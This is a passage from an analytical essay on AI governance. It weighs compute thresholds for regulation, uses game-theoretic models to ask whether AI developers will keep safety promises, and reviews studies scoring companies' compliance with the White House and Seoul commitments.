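The companies' positions don't fit the theory neatly either. Meta is a rich incumbent, yet it refused to sign the EU code. Cohere is much smaller and signed it, though the expensive safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. Gomez therefore seems willing to accept rules backed by law, as long as his largest competitors don't write them. He has an interest here too, since his company competes with them.

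A threshold that exempts start-ups doesn't resolve Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. Anthropic wrote the draft bill that circulated in Congress in October, and a company that drafts a law can still make its own methods the standard. The EU's procedure addresses the complaint better, because independent experts wrote the code and companies could publicly object to the draft. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for Congress to create an expert agency that would also promote competition. Such an agency would at least have a reason to notice when a safety rule was keeping competitors out.

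### The dispute over the compute threshold

Sacks's most specific complaint is that the 10²⁵-operation threshold is about 100 times too low, because the leading models take about 10²⁷ operations to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In an October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He thought the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

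| Rule | Operations used in training | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10²⁵ | None, but a developer can contest its classification |
| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ | A set level of AI revenue or research spending |
| California SB 53, strictest duties | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in annual revenue |

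A rough calculation supports Sacks on the number. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which cost around $17 million at $2.50 an hour. A well-funded start-up can pay that now, and more companies will be able to as chips get cheaper.

But the calculation omits the second condition in Anthropic's proposal. If Congress requires both conditions and sets the second one high, a start-up can train a model above 10²⁵ and remain exempt. Requiring both would then protect small companies more than raising the compute threshold would.

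The two sides also mean different things by the frontier. Sacks compares a model with the best ones of the day, so his threshold has to rise as those models grow. Anthropic is worried about what a model can do, and it expects dangerous abilities to need less computing power over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a developer could match today's 10²⁷-operation models with 10²⁶ operations in a little over two years, and with 10²⁵ in about four and a half. At that rate, if today's best models are dangerous enough to need outside testing, a threshold of 10²⁶ would start to miss equally dangerous ones by early 2029. But a threshold of 10²⁵ is already far too low if only the leading models of each period need testing.

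Legislators could regulate capabilities directly, as OpenAI has asked, instead of setting a compute threshold. However, a developer would then have to test its model to find out whether the law required testing. A compute threshold is crude, but a developer knows before training starts whether a model will exceed it. Anthropic's suggestion to review the threshold annually and move gradually towards capability tests seems the most practical compromise, as long as the officials who revise the threshold don't depend on the largest developers for evidence.

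## What game the developers are playing

Fines and audits are meant to change what a developer gains by going fast. How big the change must be depends on the game the developers are playing. In the payoff table at the start, a developer gets 5 by going fast against a careful rival, 3 if both are careful, 1 if both go fast, and 0 if it is careful and its rival goes fast.

### What a penalty has to achieve

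A developer gains 2 points by going fast against a careful rival, so an authority that catches breaches with probability p needs a penalty of at least 2/p to deter it. With a 50% chance of detection the minimum penalty is 4, as before, but with a 10% chance it is 20, which is four times the most a developer can win in a round. A company may be unable to pay that much, so when detection rates are low, catching more breaches is better than raising the penalty.

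An expected penalty between 1 and 2 makes each developer want to do the opposite of what the other does. At 1.5, for example, going fast earns 3.5 against a careful rival and −0.5 against a fast one, while being careful still earns 3 against a careful rival and 0 against a fast one. Game theorists call this chicken, and its likely result is that one developer goes fast and the other is careful. A weak fine could therefore reward whichever company commits to speed first.

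### How future rounds can replace a penalty

Rivals can also punish each other. Suppose A and B play the same game repeatedly, and each is careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast in every later round. Let w be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. Being careful forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + ..., or 3/(1 − w). Going fast is worth 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Being careful is at least as good if w is 0.5 or more. If w is 0.9, being careful is worth 30 and going fast is worth 14.

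This works only if developers expect the race to continue. If w is 0.9 but the race has a 50% chance of ending after each round, the effective weight is 0.45. Care is then worth about 5.5 and cheating about 5.8, so developers do better by cheating. With w still at 0.9, care remains the better choice as long as the chance of ending is below about 44%. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* likewise argues that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a game that developers play once, which weakens their reasons to cooperate.

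Punishment must also come soon enough. If B takes k rounds to notice that A is cheating, A collects 5 in each of them, and care holds only if wᵏ is at least 0.5. At a weight of 0.9, care holds if B takes six rounds to notice (0.9⁶ is about 0.53) but not if B takes seven (0.48). At a weight of 0.8, the limit is three rounds.

Going fast forever is a crude punishment because it also hurts the developer imposing it. If B misread an innocent research project as a breach, both developers would drop permanently from 3 points a round to 1. A more forgiving rule, under which a developer returns to being careful if its rival does, avoids this permanent loss but reduces the penalty for cheating.

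### When a promise can be enough

The next version of the game lowers the 5 to 2 and keeps the other numbers the same. This change is an assumption that may or may not be true of AI.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A is fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this assurance game, A does best by matching B. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, being careful is worth 3q to A and going fast is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A does better by being careful if q is above 50%. Even a pledge with no penalty for breaking it can change A's choice, because it may raise q from 40% to 60%.

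Being careful is harder to justify with more rivals. Suppose one fast rival is enough to spoil the benefit of being careful, and that A judges each rival separately. A has to think each rival is at least 71% likely to be careful if there are two, and at least 87% likely if there are five.

Repeated play can also turn the original prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. It remains stable for both developers to go fast in every round, because neither gains by being careful alone. But at a weight of 0.9, a developer that starts out careful and retaliates if its rival goes fast loses 1 point against a rival that always goes fast, and gains 16 against one that plays the same way it does. Starting out careful is therefore worthwhile if the developer sees at least a 6% chance that its rival will do the same, provided that it would notice a breach after one round.

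Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, listed five factors that favour cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Each corresponds to a number in the game:

| Factor | What it refers to | Change that favours care |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The chance that the rival is careful | Higher |
| Shared upside | The 3 when both are careful | Higher |
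| Low exposure | The 0 for being careful alone | Higher |
| Low advantage | The 5 for going fast alone | Lower |
| Shared downside | The 1 when both go fast | Lower |

Trust differs from the other four factors because no amount of it is enough with the original payoffs. Once the 5 has fallen below 3, trust decides the outcome. The paper also warns that trust tends to build or collapse in cycles, since each company reacts to how far the other seems to trust it.

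Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were not sure that the advantage of being first to market is as large as people assume. A company that enters later can use the leader's research and learn what customers want, and some studies have found that these benefits often outweigh the first company's advantage. If that were true of AI, developers would have much less reason to cut safety work.

### Formal models of an AI race

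Some models derive the payoffs from assumptions about how a race works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a single race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, or how much they mind losing to each other.

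Suppose there are n teams, their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en), with s capped at 1.

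If µ and the enmity between teams (e) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. With two teams, halving the enmity would remove the risk.

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when all the teams can see each other's capabilities. The leading team then sets its safety at its lead divided by e, so a team with a narrow lead chooses little safety. With two teams, and µ and e again at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. But the race happens only once, so no team can use what it sees to punish a rival for neglecting safety.

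Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add pledges and punishment. In their model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. An unsafe developer avoids the cost of precautions and moves faster than a safe one, but a disaster may take away everything it has won. Developers don't calculate their best move; they copy whoever is doing well. If the unsafe ones are 1.5 times as fast, the result depends on the risk of disaster:

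- Below 33%, unsafe development spreads, and the developers are collectively better off for it.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe development usually spreads anyway.
- Above 78%, safe development spreads without any rule.

Rules are needed only in the middle range of risk, but a regulator may not know the risk in advance. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) had already studied sanctions and rewards in the same race. Han and colleagues point out that punishing all unsafe development can suppress useful innovation when the risk is low. In their model, developers therefore choose whether to pledge safety, and only those who break a pledge face punishment. Developers who openly refuse to pledge can go fast, and they do well when the risk is low. In much of the middle range, the most successful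 developers pledge, keep their word and punish those who cheat. Pledges backed by sanctions gave good results at every level of risk, whether rivals or an institution imposed the sanctions.

The punishment in this model is severe. In one example it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer, and slows the punisher by only 0.3. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that pledge and then cheat survive. Han and colleagues don't discuss pledges without any sanction, but their payoffs suggest that a developer paired with an honest one would then earn more by cheating whenever the risk of disaster was below about two-thirds, which covers most of the middle range. Their result therefore supports enforceable pledges, but AI developers have mostly made unenforceable ones.

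The warning about over-regulation also rests on the doubtful assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If the model counted harm to the public, unsafe development would look much less attractive when the risk of disaster is low.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), AI language models played a similar race that had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward. The models' choices were more extreme and less varied than people's, so simulations with AI players may be a poor guide to how executives behave.

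### Two models from 2026

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that arriving first improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but that a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI models more capable.

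Each developer will delay another month only if doing so reduces the danger enough. Under a common rule that maximised the developers' joint value, a 0.25% cut in the cumulative hazard would justify the month. When three developers race, each requires a cut of 8.3%. About 0.5 percentage points of the difference arise because each developer counts only its own third of the danger it adds, and the other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

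| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three under a common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

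The best common rule is close to a complete halt, so the last row is probably a better guide to what governments might accept. If only one of the three developers slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, and this drop is about 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. If audits led every developer to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the developers did not respond by racing harder.

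These percentages are illustrative. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that chance is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The model leaves out retaliation, because each developer chooses one share of computing power to spend on research and keeps it throughout.

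*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profits, yet they can sometimes restrain themselves without a government. When the danger is low, they race. When it is high, keeping pace with safety research is stable and all-out racing is not. In between, both are stable and the result depends on what each firm expects of the other, as in an assurance game.

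For a constant level of danger, the two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety research compared with the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, so a government could make restraint easier by paying for safety research, even without regulating the firms.

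Restraint depends on two further conditions. Safety research can't start too far behind, because the leader would then lose too much by waiting and would keep racing. In the middle range, the firms must also learn of each other's progress fairly quickly. A firm that develops models in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond, and if the delay is long enough, the firm gains by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking a company's unreleased models.

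This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safer when they know less, but that finding applies to a race that happens only once. In such a race, a team that learns its lead is small cuts safety to protect it. When firms can respond to each other, each knows that speeding up would lead its rival to do the same. Evaluators would therefore help more by reporting breaches of an agreement than by only telling each company how close its rivals were.

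### Which game fits AI developers

A developer's incentive to be careful depends largely on who suffers when something goes wrong. If its own customers suffer, the market already gives it a reason to be careful. A disaster that ruined the whole industry would also hurt the developer that caused it, but that may not be enough to slow it down. Suppose that going fast against a careful rival adds a chance x of a disaster that leaves the developer with a payoff of 0 instead of 5. Going fast is then worth 5(1 − x), which is less than the 3 it would get by being careful only if x is above 40%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophic risk were 5% to 10%, and a single developer adds only part of that risk.

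The answer changes if the people in charge care about more than their company. If they count a disaster as a loss of 20 points because so many others would die, an added risk of just over 8% is enough. Two chief executives could therefore agree about the risk and still be playing different games if one worries about bankruptcy and the other about extinction. Some accidents fall between these cases because they badly hurt outsiders without ruining the developer, such as a cyberattack by an AI agent. The prisoner's dilemma fits these accidents best, since the developer bears only part of the harm.

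The number of rivals is discouraging. At least five American companies build frontier models, and Gan's results are already near their worst at four. Retaliation is also hard to limit to the company that cheats, because the other four can punish it only by speeding up, which means racing each other too.

The developers' leads are also small. Meta reached the leading group by October 2026 even after delaying a model for months. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with such a small lead can take almost no safety precautions without being overtaken. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also expect close rivals to find cooperation harder. However, close rivals can retaliate quickly, which helps cooperation if they can see when one of them stops cooperating.

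Some promises are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a safety report, but outsiders can't easily see how fast it is training its next model. Anthropic's delay of Mythos showed that a developer can have a powerful model for four months before the public can use it. If a round lasts a month, a breach that stayed hidden for four months would make cheating worthwhile at a weight of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

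Which game the developers are playing depends on the promise. A promise to publish test results takes little effort to keep, is easy to check, and comes up again with each new model, so developers may well keep it for fear of how rivals and customers would respond if they didn't. A promise to train more slowly is hard to check and could put a developer behind its rivals, at a time when some developers think that AI able to improve itself could soon decide the race. That is close to the original prisoner's dilemma, unless the people in charge are very worried about disaster. Their public statements don't show which game they are in, because an executive in an assurance game might call on everyone to slow down together, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by saying so.

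### Chinese developers outside the agreement

Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom industry expert, suspects American companies of this. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he says in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Many American politicians worry instead that their own companies would slow down and China's would not. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China. Amodei said the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was the possibility that China would keep going.

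China shows little sign of joining a slowdown. Xi Jinping did not agree to one when he met Trump in September 2026. China's foreign ministry accused the heads of American AI companies of spreading threat narratives and provoking confrontation, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian report citing The Washington Post. Amodei had called for tighter controls on chip exports to China alongside a slowdown. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article, argues that a slowdown binding both countries would preserve America's lead just as China was catching up and adding electricity supply much faster.

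An agreement among American developers might still be worthwhile. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and pick up ideas from published research. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

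ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. Gan's model, which leaves out foreign rivals, gives a rough estimate of the delay: cutting research from 50% to 25% of computing power stretches the period from 18 months to 22.

The drawback of both arguments is that the measures that best protect the American lead also slow AI the least. A limit that delays American developers by only four months also gives safety researchers only four more months. ChinaTalk acknowledges that holding back a finished model doesn't slow the growth of capabilities at all.

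A short delay still seems to leave American developers with most of their lead. If they all copied Anthropic's six-week delay and Chinese developers did not slow down, the lead would shrink by about six weeks. Amodei's proposed wait of up to 90 days before a company uses a new model to improve later ones could shrink it more, because the wait would apply repeatedly. If each wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days while Chinese progress continued at the same speed, most of the lead would be gone after the second wait and all of it after the third. That assumption is pessimistic, since Chinese developers would have less to copy.

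American companies could also lose customers. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, fell from around 70% to about 30% in a year. Input that costs $5 on GPT-5.5 costs $0.14 on one DeepSeek model. But American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market, and ChinaTalk doubts that the revenue they gave up by slowing down would necessarily go to Chinese developers.

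Formal models of a race between countries give no simple answer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the United States and China as two identical players and acknowledges that private companies may also be players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that one country is ahead and argues that self-interest could lead both to a moratorium. In the second model, a country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing lowers safety from 1 to 0.85. If 0.85 is the chance of avoiding disaster, a country whose rival has stopped does better by stopping too whenever W is below 0.15, even if racing would guarantee victory. Leaders who think the winner will dominate the world put W far higher, which makes the moratorium much less attractive to them.

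In *Racing to the Precipice*, the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner is. An agreement among American companies alone would therefore reduce the danger if it made them more careful and one of them still won, but would increase it if it let a less careful Chinese developer win.

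## Whether companies do what they signed

If game theory describes developers well, they should mostly keep promises that require little sacrifice and are easy to check. They should be less likely to keep promises that require a lot of sacrifice or that outsiders can't easily check. Several groups have scored the companies' conduct, and the results roughly fit this prediction. But the scorers rely heavily on what the companies disclose, so the promises that are hard to check are also the ones they have the most trouble scoring.

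### Scores for the White House commitments

The most detailed study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met. They searched documents up to 31 December 2024 and did not count leaks or news reports.

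| Company | Score | In the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | No |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | No |
| Cohere | 43% | No |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | No |
| Apple | 13% | No |

The companies' average score was 53.3%. The scoring is a little unfair to Apple, which signed in July 2024 and had only five months to act before the search ended, while the other companies had at least 15.

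Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A low score doesn't prove that a company's security is poor, since it may have good reasons for not describing its defences, and some signatories largely don't develop models. However, at least one company earned each of the three points available, so companies can evidently disclose something about their security.

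Companies scored highest, with an average of 92%, on the promise to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. Half of the companies earned these points automatically because they didn't make models that produce sound or images. This promise accounts for four of the 30 indicators, and without those four the overall average would fall to about 47%.

The results for individual indicators fit the companies' incentives fairly well. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Difficulty can't explain every result, though. None of the 16 companies earned the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand AI, which would surely be one of the easier promises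 to keep.

### How a company earns or loses a point

One indicator is whether a company includes its AI systems in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who report flaws. Salesforce had a bug bounty and cited it as one way it had met the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues found no statement that the programme covered Salesforce's AI systems, so they gave the company 0 on this indicator.

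The promise on outside reporting has only one other indicator, and Salesforce got 0 for that too, so it scored 0% on the promise. Its overall score was 15 out of 30, or 50%. If Salesforce had added a sentence to its website saying that the bounty covered AI, its overall score would have risen to 53%, even if the programme had covered AI all along.

A company can also earn a point while doing something that undermines the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, because companies promised only to work on "protecting children".

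A zero means the researchers found too little evidence, and the company may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish anything, so a search of public documents can miss a lot. DeepSeek, for example, signed the Chinese pledges of December 2024 and has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A study like the one on the White House promises would have given DeepSeek no credit for those tests.

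The scoring also required considerable judgment. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. If each gave a point about half the time, they would have agreed in about half the cases by chance, so their agreement was about midway between chance and perfect agreement. All four researchers discussed the disputed cases until they agreed on a score. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, which suggests that companies could also interpret the same commitment in different ways.

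### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, all 16 original signatories agreed to publish one before the Paris summit. That summit opened on 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to 20.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* keeps a list of what each signatory has published. This was the position in December 2025, ten months after the deadline:

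| What the company had published | Original 16 signatories | The four that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| A related document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the original 16 companies had therefore kept the promise by then, and 12 of the full 20 had. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had not provided a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

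Some companies published late. xAI had only a draft at the deadline and replaced it with a final version in August 2025. Nvidia was still missing from METR's list in March 2025. It may have had less time to prepare, because the British government added the later signatories to the official record, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), only three days before the Paris summit.

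The count was still twelve companies in June 2026, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Zhang and colleagues also find that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI), have published no framework.

The Seoul text lets companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. That might justify omitting some details from a framework, but it hardly justifies publishing no framework at all. Mistral AI may have a better defence on substance, because it signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. That chapter requires a framework, so Mistral may well have written one that European officials can read. It would then have done most of what the Seoul commitments were meant to achieve, while still breaking its promise to publish.

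A 60% publication rate is disappointing for a promise so easy to keep. But the signatories that have not published are mostly smaller developers, and the American companies that lead the field have all published something.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a framework is weak evidence of how much it restrains the company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each criterion they recorded a score, the supporting passages and how the company could improve.

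Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of every rival |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding who is responsible and who checks | 20% | 75% |

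The gap is widest in the last row, which covers measures that require no new science. A company can appoint a risk executive or have its internal auditors check compliance, as banks have done for years. But only Anthropic described a role like chief risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The scores for setting limits matter most for judging the Seoul promise, because the signatories agreed to define when a risk becomes intolerable. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many of their thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. So a company can publish a framework, as it promised, and still leave out most of what it agreed to include.

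Vague wording also makes a breach nearly impossible to prove. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, so a company that briefly considered a pause and then carried on would still have complied.

The criteria are demanding, and SaferAI's own staff helped develop them. Siméon Campos, one of the raters, was also the lead author of the risk-management scheme the criteria come from. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. They also rated what the companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. A developer with a short, careless framework could still have excellent safety staff. The complaint that the standard is too high applies less to their 54% figure, which is based only on commitments that at least one AI company has already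 made.

### Two wider report cards

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of how open they are about their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release.

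Part of the fall came from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages don't cover the same companies or indicators. The index also scores companies on disclosing many things that no company has promised to disclose, such as details of training data. IBM's high score shows that a large company can disclose far more than most do, though IBM is not competing to build the most capable model and may lose less by being open.

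For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company got an A in any category.

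The experts used public information and the companies' answers to a survey. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and xAI did not respond. The three companies that failed are among those four, so their grades may partly reflect the missing answers. Mistral AI objected that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. This objection is fair for some of the criteria, but it doesn't explain why the company didn't answer the survey.

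These grades are opinions about how responsible a company is, and a company can get a bad one without breaking a promise. For example, the reviewers criticised the companies' growing military work, which none of the 2023 White House commitments forbids. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns, and is best known for its 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development. Its index is useful for comparing companies, but somewhat less useful for grading the industry as a whole.

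### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Even the clearest White House promise, to publish a safety report with every significant new public model, has led to a dispute. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, on 16 April. The card was short, and critics complained that it included too little about the tests for dangerous capabilities.

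Google answered that the March release was experimental, that it had already done safety testing, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

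Neither pledge defines a public release or sets a date for the report. Google can argue that it kept to the wording, because it published a report about three weeks later. But members of the public were using the model during those weeks, and a model's official experimental status doesn't matter to someone who wants help with a cyberattack. If the promise was meant to let outsiders judge a model's risks when they became exposed to them, Google did not keep it.

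OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. The White House commitments cover only models more powerful overall than the company's current best, so the release probably complied with them. However, this left OpenAI to decide which of its models the commitments covered.

A scorer using yes-or-no indicators has to count each of these cases as a commitment kept or broken. A report published three weeks late would earn the same point as one published on time, if both appeared before the scoring date.

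### Whether the promise made the difference

A good score shows at most that a company did what it promised. It doesn't show whether the company would have done the same without promising, or whether anyone was safer as a result. Suppose a developer keeps a promise to red-team its next model. If it had red-teamed every earlier model too, the promise changed nothing. If the testers missed a weakness that criminals later used, the testing didn't prevent that harm.

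The Seoul deadline is some of the best evidence that a promise changed what companies did. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published their frameworks in early February 2025, within days of the Paris summit, and xAI published its draft. Six companies are very unlikely to have chosen the same fortnight by coincidence, so the promise, or the embarrassment of arriving in Paris without having kept it, probably determined when they published.

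It is harder to say whether the companies would have published frameworks without the Seoul commitments. All twelve companies on METR's list signed them, but that is weak evidence that signing leads to publishing. A company that already meant to write a framework had little reason not to sign, and one that opposed the idea had a good reason to stay away. The three earliest frameworks also came out before the Seoul summit, so it can't have caused them.

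Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require each company to report, perhaps six months later, what it changed because of the pledge. The report would be useful even if a company exaggerated, because outsiders could compare it with the company's earlier documents.

### Why the Forum's high scores don't show that membership works

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places in the White House study, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. This does not prove that membership makes companies more responsible, though supporters of industry bodies could easily read it that way.

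Part of the gap comes from the scoring. One indicator gives a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and most of the companies that earned it did so by belonging to the Forum. But removing the indicator would narrow the gap by only about two percentage points, so most of it must have other causes.

The main one is probably the Forum's entry rules, which admit only frontier developers that already show a commitment to safety. The White House commitments were also written with such companies in mind. Palantir and Salesforce mostly sell software to other organisations, and would have less to say about the security of frontier models whether or not they belonged to the Forum. The members are also large or well-funded, so they can afford to hire people to write safety documents.

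The date of signing is a further problem, because the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. All six Forum members signed in July, so the study can hardly separate the effect of joining from whatever made those companies sign early. The other July signatory, Inflection, scored only 37%, but this is weak evidence that membership helped. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, which is enough to explain a low score at the end of the year.

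A better test would score the same companies before and after they joined, and compare them with similar companies that stayed out. Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, would be the natural ones to study. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so the earlier scores in this example are invented. Suppose Meta rose from 45% before joining to 67% afterwards, while Nvidia, which wasn't a member, rose from 35% to 50% over the same period. Meta's gain would be 7 points larger than Nvidia's, which would be a rough estimate of what membership added. But two companies are too few to rule out some other cause, such as a new head of safety at one of them.

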